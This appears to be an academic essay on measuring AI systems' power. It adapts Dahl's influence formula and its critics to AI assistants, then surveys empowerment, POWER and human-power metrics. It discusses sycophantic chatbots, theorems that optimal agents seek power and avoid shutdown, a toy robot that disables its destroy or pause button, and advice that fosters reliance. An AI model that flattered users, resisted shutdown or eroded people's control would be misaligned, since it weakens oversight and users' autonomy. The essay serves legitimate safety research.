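Bachrach and Baratz also describe a hypothetical Southern community whose white residents obey a court's desegregation order. Officials fear prosecution for contempt, and businessmen fear a boycott. Moderates accept the ruling, or at least the court's right to make it. Some people follow neighbours they respect, and most residents conform, barely aware that they have reversed their position. All of them count equally towards a compliance rate, but if the threat of prosecution disappeared, probably only the officials would lose their reason to obey.

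### The chameleon

Subtracting a baseline doesn't help if the baseline comes from misleading records. Dahl ran into this problem when he and his colleagues March and Nasatir tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions. They studied foreign policy separately from tax and economic policy. All 34 had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, long enough to leave many recorded votes.

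In Dahl's simplified account, a senator does one of three things before a vote: he works for the bill, works against it, or does nothing. His power when he works for it is the probability that it passes with his support minus the probability that it passes if he does nothing. His power when he works against it is the probability that it passes if he does nothing minus the probability that it passes against his opposition. Adding the two cancels the "does nothing" term:

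M* = P(bill passes | senator works for it) − P(bill passes | senator works against it)

Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote, so Dahl and his colleagues used each senator's recorded vote as a sign of his earlier efforts. A recorded vote is always for or against, so it cannot show that a senator did nothing, but M* does not need that information.

In the end they used a related measure that compared senators in pairs. The 34 senators form 561 possible pairs, and the study tabulated 158 of these for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy. Ordinarily, Senator George ranked above Senator Knowland if bills passed more often when George voted for them and Knowland against than when they did the reverse. George, Hoey and Maybank were in the top group in both fields. Dahl found the rankings roughly consistent with what people already knew about the Senate.

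However, a senator with no influence could also reach the top of the ranking. Dahl calls him a chameleon. He takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails, so his M* is 1, the maximum. In reality, the Senate has power over him. The satellite, a special case, copies one powerful colleague. If Hoey had simply followed George (Dahl had no evidence that he did), he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

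An AI assistant is a chameleon if it predicts what each user wants and then recommends it. In the example below, 60 per cent of users want insurer X, the rest want insurer Y, and all of them buy what they already wanted.

| How the assistant chooses its recommendation | Compliance rate | Share choosing X after "choose X" | Share choosing X after "choose Y" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses each user's preference correctly | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
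| The operator assigns X or Y by coin toss | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The assistant changes nobody's choice in either row. But in the first row, a researcher who compared users who received different recommendations would conclude that the assistant had complete control.

Chatbots can behave like this without a separate system for predicting preferences, because users often reveal what they want to hear. Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users or flatter them because they want to hear it, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did. Testers can detect it by asking the same question several times and stating a different opinion each time. If a chatbot recommends X in 95 per cent of conversations where the user leans towards X and in 15 per cent of those where she leans towards Y, the user's stated opinion has an M of 0.80 over the chatbot. The chatbot's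 M over the user is a separate quantity and could be zero.

A chatbot's power over people could be substantial even if it never disagrees with them. Suppose people who have half decided to quit their jobs describe the plan to a chatbot, which praises it. If 30 per cent of them would have resigned without the conversation and 45 per cent resign after it, the chatbot has an M of 0.15 over resignations. A study that only compared the chatbot's advice with users' stated opinions would find perfect agreement and miss this effect. Agreement may also affect later choices. In the mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a message can recommend what a person would have done anyway and still make that person more reliant on the adviser. Checking each message for an immediate change in behaviour would not reveal this increased reliance.

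Dahl saw that a researcher could in principle correct his ranking by treating a chameleon's votes as "doing nothing" and counting only the bills on which the chameleon had worked. That requires observing senators before the vote, and Dahl thought such observations would probably never exist in large numbers. The operator of an AI assistant can get comparable data more easily, by asking some users what they intend to choose before the assistant answers. People may then stick to a choice because they have stated it, but the operator can avoid this problem by assigning recommendations at random.

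### Anticipated reactions

People may adjust to a system before it acts, like job applicants who copy phrases from an advertisement into their CVs because they expect software to read them. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, which Carl Friedrich described in 1937.

For example, a video platform introduces software that removes health videos mentioning a certain drug. Creators hear about the rule, and the share of health uploads that mention the drug falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The software removes half of those. A report on removals would describe a minor filter that affects 1 per cent of health uploads, but the share that mention the drug and stay online has fallen from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, nearly all of it because of creators' own caution. The software's warnings may have an M close to zero, because the few creators who still mention the drug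 are the ones who don't care about warnings. The platform could measure the full effect by introducing the rule for randomly chosen groups of creators on different dates and comparing what they upload, provided that the later groups have not already heard about it.

Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* explains that Dahl changed his definition in 1976 partly to account for such cases. Following a book by his student Jack Nagel, Dahl defined power by the effect of A's preferences, rather than A's acts, on B's behaviour. A researcher who doubts that software has preferences can use its policy instead, and calculate the probability that creators mention the drug when the software penalises doing so, minus the probability when the software permits it. Creators may also be mistaken about the policy. Bachrach and Baratz suggest a rule of "misanticipated reactions" for people who grudgingly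 do what they think someone wants, then learn that they misread that person or that no penalty was coming.

A weak actor can also look powerful if it asks only for what it expects others to accept. Bachrach and Baratz describe a President who sends Congress only bills that a majority will probably like. Congress passes all of them, but that doesn't show that he has power over it. Similarly, an AI purchasing agent might want delivery by Wednesday, predict that the supplier will refuse, and ask for Friday instead. The supplier agrees every time, so the compliance rate is 100 per cent, even though the expected refusal led the agent to ask for a date two days later than it wanted. Researchers could detect this by rerunning the agent after telling it that the supplier will accept any date. The difference between the two requested dates measures how far the agent gave way in advance.

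### Options that people never see

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, measured influence partly by counting who got their way. According to *Power: A Radical View*, by the political theorist Steven Lukes, Dahl recorded who had proposed the alternatives that the city adopted, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and whose proposals had failed. Dahl considered the people with the largest share of the successes the most influential. They were different people in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

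Bachrach and Baratz objected in a 1962 article that people also have power when they can keep an issue from coming up for decision. This agenda control, also called the "second face" of power, can work through rules and customs that favour some people's concerns over others', which Bachrach and Baratz, following E. E. Schattschneider, call the "mobilization of bias". Their 1963 article takes an example from a study of Springdale, a small town. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet in a town where rural values dominated, most leaders were not professionals, and people traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. Because the administrators never made a proposal, a researcher counting successes and defeats would have found neither.

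The rate at which people follow an AI system's recommendations can understate its influence when the system also narrows their options. Suppose an AI hiring tool reduces 200 applicants to a ranked shortlist of five, and managers appoint one of the other four instead of the top-ranked applicant half the time. If managers who read all 200 applications would choose someone outside the shortlist 70 per cent of the time, the shortlist has changed at least 70 per cent of appointments. Few employers would pay managers to read every application. A cheaper test is to add a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to each shortlist, without labelling them, and record how often managers appoint them.

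Researchers have long disagreed about whether they can study decisions that nobody made. Bachrach and Baratz concede that a "nondecision" is invisible, but argue that researchers can observe the suppressed grievance and the practices that suppress it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) replies that their approach does not help empirical analysis, and that it confuses covert control by particular people with a more general mobilization of bias. Software makes the two easier to separate. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants can keep the rejected applications and rerun the software with a different ranking rule, to see how much of the outcome came from the rule and how much from the mix of applicants. But even a complete log would not include people who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

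### Changed wants

*Power: A Radical View* (Lukes, first edition 1974) added a "third dimension" of power, in which the powerful avert conflict by shaping what other people believe and want, so that those people accept their position and have no grievance to suppress. Lukes thinks no view of power is adequate unless it can account for this.

This kind of power interferes with measurement by changing the baseline. For example, an operator might give a shopping assistant to a random half of its customers and make the other half wait a year. The operator might then withhold the assistant's recommendation from some of the long-term users for a day.

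| Customers | Share choosing the premium brand |
|---|---|
| Still waiting for the assistant | 20% |
| A year of use, no recommendation today | 58% |
| A year of use, recommendation today | 60% |

Today's recommendation has an M of 0.02, but the year of use before it has an M of 0.38. A researcher who tested only the latest recommendation would conclude that customers simply like the premium brand, which is true by now. Measuring the effect of the full year requires a comparison group of people who have not used the assistant, and the result will understate the effect if they pick up the new tastes from friends who have. Oberman's model measures a person's losses by what that person wanted at the start and leaves changes in wants for later work.

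The table doesn't show that the assistant harmed anyone, since the assistant may have taught customers that the cheap brand falls apart within a month. Lukes originally held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. In the second edition he called this a mistake, partly because power can also advance other people's interests. But to say when shaping people's wants amounts to domination, he still needs to distinguish what they want from what is in their interests.

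### Whether anyone can observe real interests

Lukes describes a latent conflict between the interests of those who exercise power and the "real interests" of those they exclude, who may not be conscious of their own interests (quoted in Understanding Society's *Lukes on power*, 2010). Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, had already attacked this kind of claim, arguing that an analyst who can assign real interests to a social class can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with him, so no evidence about its behaviour could prove him wrong. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) reports a related criticism, that Lukes defines interests in terms of hypothetical desires. Lukes answers that the idea is not inherently paternalistic and that researchers can use it to frame hypotheses that evidence could confirm or refute.

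Lukes's later encyclopedia entry on power (2012) describes rival explanations for why people quietly accept their situation, and these explanations lead to different predictions. For example, workers might tell their employer that they are happy with the shifts an AI scheduling program gives them. James Scott argues that people under domination hide their dissent and resist out of sight. If he is right about these workers, they will complain in an anonymous survey and secretly swap shifts. Jon Elster argues instead that people adapt their preferences to what seems feasible. If that explains the workers' contentment, they will start to want different shifts once the employer makes them available. The third dimension of power would be a better explanation if their contentment depended on a false claim from the program, such as that everyone works the same number of nights, and faded when they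 saw the full rota.

Researchers can use these tests without first deciding what the workers' real interests are, but the tests do not settle everything, because even well-informed people have conflicting interests, such as sleep and higher pay for night work. Baldwin raises this problem about a study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, which Lukes used to show how steelworkers could submit to something that harmed them. Lukes repeatedly assumed no trade-off between cleaner air and jobs, but Baldwin thinks this trade-off is the central issue.

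Baldwin prefers Dahl's solution, which is to define power and interests separately. A researcher would first report that a year with the shopping assistant raised demand for the premium brand from 20 to 58 per cent, and then use other evidence to argue whether customers are better off. Dahl pointed out that we can still say anything about power and interests with separate definitions that we could say with linked ones. Separate definitions are also more practical for AI. According to Baldwin, Lukes still requires power to benefit whoever holds it, so applying his definition to an AI system would mean deciding what the system's interests are.

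### Actions that need no compliance

An AI agent that manages a household's bills finds a cheaper electricity contract and switches to it. It makes no recommendation, so nobody accepts or refuses one. Over a month, the agent takes 50 actions, asks for approval for five and gets it for four. Its approval rate is 80 per cent, but that rate covers only a tenth of its actions.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish between power, where B chooses whether to comply, and force, where A must achieve its aim without B's compliance. A robber who gets a wallet by threatening its owner has exercised power, while one who has to kill the owner to get it has used force. When an agent that the householder has authorised changes her electricity contract, she makes no choice about the contract either, although "force" is an odd word for this. As with the rejected loan applicant, M is zero if her behaviour stays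 the same. To measure the agent's effect, researchers would have to assign it to households at random and compare outcomes such as contracts and bank balances between those that receive it and those that don't. They would also need a log of which actions the householder approved, noticed or could still undo.

Oberman's model measures an AI system's power by how far the system can move events from the course they would otherwise take, so it puts advice and direct action on the same scale. By this measure, a system whose advice a person always follows has as much power as one that acts directly. In practice, delegating to the system also removes the person's chance to refuse.

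Records of penalties are misleading for a different reason. Bachrach and Baratz regard carrying out a threat as an admission of defeat, since the threat alone should have been enough. A purchasing agent that cancels 40 late orders may therefore have less power over its suppliers than one that cancels none because its threats always work. Bachrach and Baratz also imagine a man who wants to die and ignores a sentry's order so that the sentry will shoot him. In their view, the man exercised power, not the sentry. Similarly, a supplier that wants to escape a contract could ignore an AI agent's threats until the agent cancels. The log would record a disobedient supplier and an agent enforcing its rule, even though the supplier had got the agent to do what it wanted.

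### Power that nobody has used

An agent may have the authority to cancel any order without ever having cancelled one or threatened to, so its logs contain no evidence of that power. In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti (2015) notes that later theorists used the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of recognising power only where someone visibly exercises it. The Senate study could only detect the effects of what senators had already done.

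Parietti also objects that Dahl's definition is circular, because saying that A "can" get B to act means that A has the power to do so. M avoids the word "can" only if a researcher can estimate its two probabilities when there are no past cases to count.

A list of the agent's permissions is not enough to measure its power, because it describes only the base of that power. Bachrach and Baratz name four conditions for a threat to work, and researchers could ask suppliers about them before anyone makes a threat. The supplier must understand what the agent wants. It must regard cancellation as a loss, and as a greater loss than whatever it would give up by complying. It must also believe that the agent would really cancel. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate this last condition with the Indians who defied the British by sitting on railway tracks, knowing that the British valued human life above obedience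 to their orders.

Testers can also stage the threat in a small randomised trial or with simulated suppliers, though simulated suppliers may give way more easily than real ones. The result will be more accurate for the first use of the threat than for the tenth. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a President who trades job appointments for votes gradually runs out of appointments, and that a threat he makes repeatedly but never carries out loses its credibility.

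### Replies in defence of Dahl

Dahl ended his 1957 article with a dialogue between a theorist and an "operationalist", who cares only about what researchers can measure. The operationalist says that the data M requires will rarely exist, so each study will measure something different. He suggests dropping the word "power" and speaking of Power 1, Power 2 and so on. The theorist accepts most of this but keeps the concept because it provides a standard for judging the measures that researchers have to use. For example, the chameleon is the most influential senator if we go by recorded votes alone, and we know this is wrong only because we can ask what the Senate would have done without him.

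Baldwin argues that Dahl's critics mistook a research method for his concept of power. Bachrach and Baratz concentrated on one of six practical definitions of influence in Dahl's *Who Governs?* and never cited his 1957 article. According to Baldwin, Lukes conceded in 2015 that the 1957 concept covers both agenda control and the shaping of wants, but still considered it too broad to have guided the New Haven research. Lukes wants a concept of power to direct researchers towards the right questions. Baldwin thinks Lukes expects too much of a definition, since good questions can come from anywhere. He also finds it ironic that people call Dahl's view one-dimensional, because Dahl once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

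Baldwin is largely right about the definition, since hidden options, changed wants and unused threats all fit M once a researcher has chosen a suitable act, response and baseline. But Lukes has a point about practice, because a researcher with only the formula and a log of accepted suggestions would have little reason to look for the applicants a hiring tool rejected. Delegation is the hardest case for Dahl because there may be no change in behaviour to measure.

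| Failure | Direction of error | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | Too high | Choices of people from whom the operator randomly withholds the advice |
| Chameleon or sycophantic assistant | Too high, even after subtracting a baseline taken from ordinary records | Choices after randomly assigned recommendations, or preferences recorded before the advice |
| People anticipate the system | Too low | Behaviour under different known policies, including what people stop doing |
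| The system anticipates people | Too high | What the system would request if it expected no refusal |
| Agenda control | Too low | The discarded options, and choices by people who see some or all of them |
| Changed wants | Too low if the study withholds only the latest advice | Wants before first use, and a group that starts much later |
| Delegation | Too low, or impossible to calculate | Outcomes with and without the agent, and a log of unapproved actions |
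| Unexercised power | Too low, often zero | Staged tests, and respondents' beliefs about what the system would do |

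## Measures of what an agent could bring about

Researchers can model an agent's situation and work out which futures its choices could lead to. This approach can capture power that the agent has but never uses, which logs cannot show. Most measures of this kind come from research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They measure power-to, so measuring power over a particular person takes a further step.

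### Futures within an agent's reach

Oberman describes an agent's power by its *feasible set*, which contains every future the agent could produce by following some policy. In a Markov decision process, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Oberman records the future that a policy produces as the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later moments counting for less.

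Suppose two purchasing agents work for the same company. One can only send emails, while the other can send emails and cancel orders. The second can bring about any future the first can, so it has at least as much power. This holds whatever the agents want, because the agent with the larger set of achievable futures can do at least as well on any goal.

Most pairs are harder to rank. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can move about freely. Similarly, if one agent can cancel orders but not spend money, and another can spend but not cancel, each has futures the other lacks. Dahl's strict rule for comparing scopes also left such pairs unranked. To rank them, a researcher has to reduce each set to a number, which takes extra input, such as a list of goals. Any measure that never falls when a set grows will rank the email-only agent no higher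 than its colleague, but such measures can differ in how they rank the agent that can cancel against the one that can spend.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the definition for an agent in state s:

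Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is how much learning the action reduces our uncertainty about that state, on average. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the definition uses the action probabilities p(a) that make it largest. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can transmit over a channel such as a noisy telephone line, and in this definition the agent is the sender and the world is the channel.

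For example, if an agent can send a parcel to any of four depots and the parcel always arrives, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the parcel reaches the intended depot only 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, empowerment falls to 0.64 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 reliable options. If the parcel ends up in the same place whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero.

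Jung and colleagues explain the maximum with an agent that has 100 actions. Ninety-nine lead to one state and the hundredth leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the outcome is nearly always the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.056 nats, which they give as roughly 0.05. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats.) The mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the agent uses the hundredth action half the time, and this is the correct figure for an agent with two distinct options.

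An AI agent might have 99 ways to look up a price and one way to cancel an order. A researcher who assumed that it used all 100 actions equally often would conclude that it had almost no influence, and one who took the frequencies from its logs would find none if it had never cancelled an order. Empowerment counts the option to cancel even if the agent never uses it, and is 0.69 nats here. But empowerment does not account for stakes, so it would still be 0.69 nats if the hundredth action cut off a hospital's oxygen supply instead of cancelling an order for paper.

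Jung and colleagues also calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, looking three steps ahead. In the situations they plotted, it ranged from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, where walls limit the taxi's movements. The software was not programmed to value passengers, but empowerment also rose near a waiting passenger because picking someone up gives the taxi another way to change its surroundings.

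The taxi has six actions and therefore 6³ = 216 sequences of three. An agent with 100 actions has ten billion sequences of five, and the standard algorithm for channel capacity has to go through all of them. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) avoids this by training a neural network to predict which actions an agent took from the states before and after them. The better the network predicts the actions, the more the outcome must depend on them. The network learns from experience of acting in the environment, so the method doesn't need the probability of every transition. However, it produces a lower bound, so a network that predicts badly will make the agent look less powerful than it is, and a test for dangerous power could miss it.

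### POWER, an average over goals

Empowerment counts outcomes without asking whether they would help anyone achieve anything. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state s can expect if it chooses perfectly. Turner and colleagues average this over a distribution of goals:

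POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

In their three-state example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The names in the table are invented.

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
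|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing but stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Tethered | Stay, or visit a neighbouring state and come straight back | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Free | Stay, or move to a neighbouring state and remain there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

An agent in Off receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent in Free can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. An agent starting in Tethered that prefers the neighbouring state can spend only every other step there.

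Turner and colleagues use POWER to study what perfectly rational agents would tend to do. They prove that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a path to Off and a path to Free, and wants only to be in one particular state. If that state is Free or its neighbour, the agent should take the path to Free. Two of the three possible goals therefore favour the path with more options.

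### Whether the choice of goals settles the result

The ranking depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal gives Off a reward of 0.7 and the other rewards stay random, Off has a POWER of 0.7 and ranks above Free. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution which rewards only the shut-down state gives that state the highest possible POWER.

According to Oberman, this prior (the assumed distribution of goals) is the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking, and critics have argued that the theorems' conclusions come mainly from it. Oberman cites the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad considers both the theorems and an informal argument that starts from misalignment. He concludes that neither supports a strong enough claim to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.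 Tarsney is more sympathetic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important kernel of truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. But in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea does not help to predict what the agent will do. This is the problem of overlapping feasible sets again, here faced by an agent choosing between them.

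Turner and colleagues answer the objection about the distribution. Free's set of futures contains a copy of Off's, made up of different states, so they can compare distributions that differ only in which state gets which rewards. In the example, moving the fixed reward of 0.7 from Off to Free, or to Free's neighbour, gives Free a POWER of about 0.75 and Off 0.50. Two of the three arrangements therefore favour Free, and in this sense Free has more POWER for "most" distributions. However, we learn little about the goals that real agents will have by counting the arrangements equally. For example, a developer who trains an agent to accept shutdown is trying to produce the one arrangement that favours Off.

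Oberman responds by avoiding a prior. Comparing feasible sets doesn't require one, although it leaves many pairs of sets unranked, and a measure of one person's losses can use that person's own goals instead.

The objection weakens predictions more than it weakens measurement. An agent can be able to cancel orders without wanting to, so the distribution of goals in POWER does not have to describe what the agent wants. A researcher can treat the distribution as a set of weights on possible outcomes, like the weights in a composite index, then publish it and test others. POWER then measures the agent's ability relative to those weights, but provides no evidence that the agent will try to gain more power.

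### Heitzig and Potham's metric of human power

POWER assumes an agent that never makes a mistake, so it overstates what a person can do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops a metric that allows for human error and proposes that AI systems act to increase it. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a revised version of the metric more fully from axioms.

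The robot does not try to learn what a person wants. It has a list of goals she might have, each a set of states in which she would consider the goal achieved, and a model of how she would act if she had each one. For every goal g, C(g) is the probability that she would reach it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is:

I = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)²

Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. The table compares the result with empowerment when there are four possible outcomes, each outcome is a goal, and the person makes no mistakes.

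| What the person can do | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's metric |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any of the four outcomes | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and the same outcome always occurs | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and each outcome is equally likely | 0 bits | −2 bits |

In the second row, she has only a 1/2 chance of reaching whichever outcome she wants, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and its logarithm is zero. Her choice of coin still affects what happens, so empowerment remains at one bit.

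Heitzig and Potham show that a short list of axioms leads to this formula. Under these axioms, all goals count equally, and adding a goal the person cannot reach changes nothing. Raising the probability of a likely goal while lowering that of an unlikely one by the same amount increases her power. Discounting everything by the same factor never changes a ranking, and power adds up across unconnected parts of life. The axioms require the exponent to exceed one but do not fix it at two. Heitzig and Potham chose two partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, running from −2 to 2 bits in the table.

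The model of human error affects how many options the robot offers. Suppose that each option leads to a different goal, and that a person is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other. By Heitzig and Potham's metric, two options then give her 0.63 bits, six give her 1.09 and twenty give her only 0.65, because she so often picks the wrong one. Empowerment for the same menus would be 1, 2.6 and 4.3 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore keep adding options, while one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's metric would stop at about six.

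### Adding up the power of several people

To combine people's power, the 2026 paper uses another formula:

P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

I is each person's own power, and ξ (xi) controls how strongly the total penalises inequality. Three of the axioms behind the total are that everyone counts alike, that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. These are the totals for two people when ξ is 1.

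| First person | Second person | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | −0.001 |

The last two rows show the intended protection. When two people each have two options, taking away one person's choice lowers the total, even if the other person gains more than a thousand options. With ξ at 1, this holds only for a gain to one other person, and large enough gains to two others would outweigh the loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to k others when k is no greater than 2^ξ − 1, so protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

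The total also falls when the population grows. One person with one bit gives a P of 1, and two such people give 0, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings. Further formulas combine P over time and across uncertain futures, and each adds a parameter that somebody has to choose.

### What a robot that maximised the metric would do

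The 2025 paper tests the idea on a small simulated grid, where a locked door blocks a human from the place she wants to reach. The robot does not know her goal and receives no reward for helping her. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour, at least in a world with one human and one obvious obstacle.

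Most of the other results are calculations on toy models. In one, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and cares only slightly about delay. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, the figure rises to 0.96, and a second request lowers it slightly. The robot therefore asks once, according to the 2026 paper. (The 2025 paper had given two requests for the same error rate.)

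In another calculation, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. The destroy button gives people an extra option, but using it would permanently deprive them of the robot's help, which the metric counts as part of their power. If the robot expects people to pause it often, or its help is valuable enough, it disables the pause button too. Measured human power can therefore increase while people lose power over the robot.

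Heitzig and Potham concede this and other side effects. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they raise aggregate human power. But this is power as the metric defines it, and elsewhere in the paper they warn that the metric will almost certainly miss subtle aspects of power. They call for independent testing of the whole approach.

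One weakness is that the list of goals may divide some goals much more finely than others, as the 2026 paper points out. For example, a list might contain twenty brands of tea and one entry for leaving one's job. Someone who can reliably achieve all 21 has log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. Losing the ability to leave her job would lower this by 0.07 bits, while losing ten of the teas would lower it by 0.93. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The result would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

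### Bystanders

A system that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an AI scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving other staff with fewer times to meet. A measure of compliance would miss this loss because the assistant asks nothing of the other staff. If a colleague could previously have booked any of four slots and can now book only one, her power, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options she has, has fallen from 2 bits to zero.

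Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus her empowerment under the trained assistant. Both figures are discounted sums over a whole episode. As in Dahl's M, the subtraction isolates the assistant's contribution. They call an action a local trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. They prove that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses such actions often enough for her losses to exceed any gains she makes elsewhere. The result follows largely from the definitions, but it shows that the harm requires no hostile intent.

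They then built a set of grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and left the bystander out of its objective. The assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27 and 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Changing the assistant's objective changed this rate greatly even when the layout stayed the same, so an assistant's effect on bystanders depends partly on what its developers train it to do. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

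Those percentages count the worlds in which the bystander lost any power, so they don't show how much she lost. They also depend on the baseline, an assistant that moves boxes at random. That assistant may sometimes clear the bystander's path, so she could count as losing power even when she has more than she would with no assistant. Yang and colleagues also use the mutual information under people's actual behaviour instead of the maximum. This is easier to estimate, but it brings back the problem of the hundred actions. A bystander who always takes the same route would score zero even if many other routes were open to her, and closing those routes would not lower her score.

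### Models and horizons

All of these measures require knowing or estimating what would happen if an agent did something it may never have done. On a grid, the programmer writes the rules that determine this. For a real purchasing agent, somebody would have to estimate how suppliers would respond to a cancellation, and the lack of such evidence is also what made unexercised power hard to measure. The formulas specify which probabilities a researcher needs, but not their values. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and of human behaviour, and so overestimate how much power people have. Researchers have nevertheless estimated empowerment for language-model agents and POWER in simple games.

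The horizon, or how far into the future the measure extends, can also reverse a ranking. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and three states. Over one step, an agent in the first state has 1.71 effective outcomes and an agent in the second has 2. Over two steps, the first has 2.17 and the second still has 2. The discount rate γ has a similar effect in POWER. As γ approaches zero and only the next step matters, Tethered is as good as Free, because having to come back makes no difference yet. A short horizon could overstate the power of a purchasing agent whose threats work now but drive suppliers away within a year.

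### From power-to to power-over

An agent that can arrange its own files in four ways and an agent that can get a supplier to deliver on any of four days both have 2 bits of empowerment, but only the second has power over anyone. Researchers could distinguish the two by counting only outcomes in the respondent's behaviour, so that S′ becomes what the supplier does. In the earlier example of a warning about insurer Y, the assistant's one choice is whether to warn, and the capacity of that choice is at least the 0.10 bits already calculated. Unlike M, capacity cannot be negative.

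Measuring the respondent's own power is not enough either, because the measurement usually assumes that everyone else keeps acting as they do now. Suppose an AI scheduling program lets a warehouse worker pick any of four shifts but could assign her one at any time. Under the program's present policy she has 2 bits of power, the same as a worker whose contract guarantees her the choice. Heitzig and Potham's metric has this limitation because it uses the robot's actual policy, and they leave people's influence over one another's power to later work. Oberman instead counts only what a person could secure regardless of what an adviser told her.

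Calculating the worker's power under each policy the program could adopt would reveal the difference. If the program can reduce her power from 2 bits to zero, it has 2 bits of power over her options, even if it has never refused her a shift. If her contract guarantees her a choice of at least two shifts, the program has 1 bit of power over her options. It has zero bits of power over the options of the worker whose contract guarantees all four shifts.

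## A model of advice that makes people more reliant

"Boxing" is a safety strategy in which developers let a system answer questions but give it no other way of acting on the world. It relies on the idea that people are free to ignore advice. Oberman studies boxing when each answer also affects how readily the person follows the next one. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but the assistant has much more power over how she gets there.

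### The two equations

The first equation describes behaviour in one round of advice:

next situation ~ (1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D(m)

T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next if the person acts as she would have without the adviser, which is Dahl's baseline. D(m) gives the probabilities if she follows the advice in message m. The influence coefficient ε is the probability that she follows the advice, so at ε = 0.3 she follows it in three rounds out of ten on average and acts on her own in the rest.

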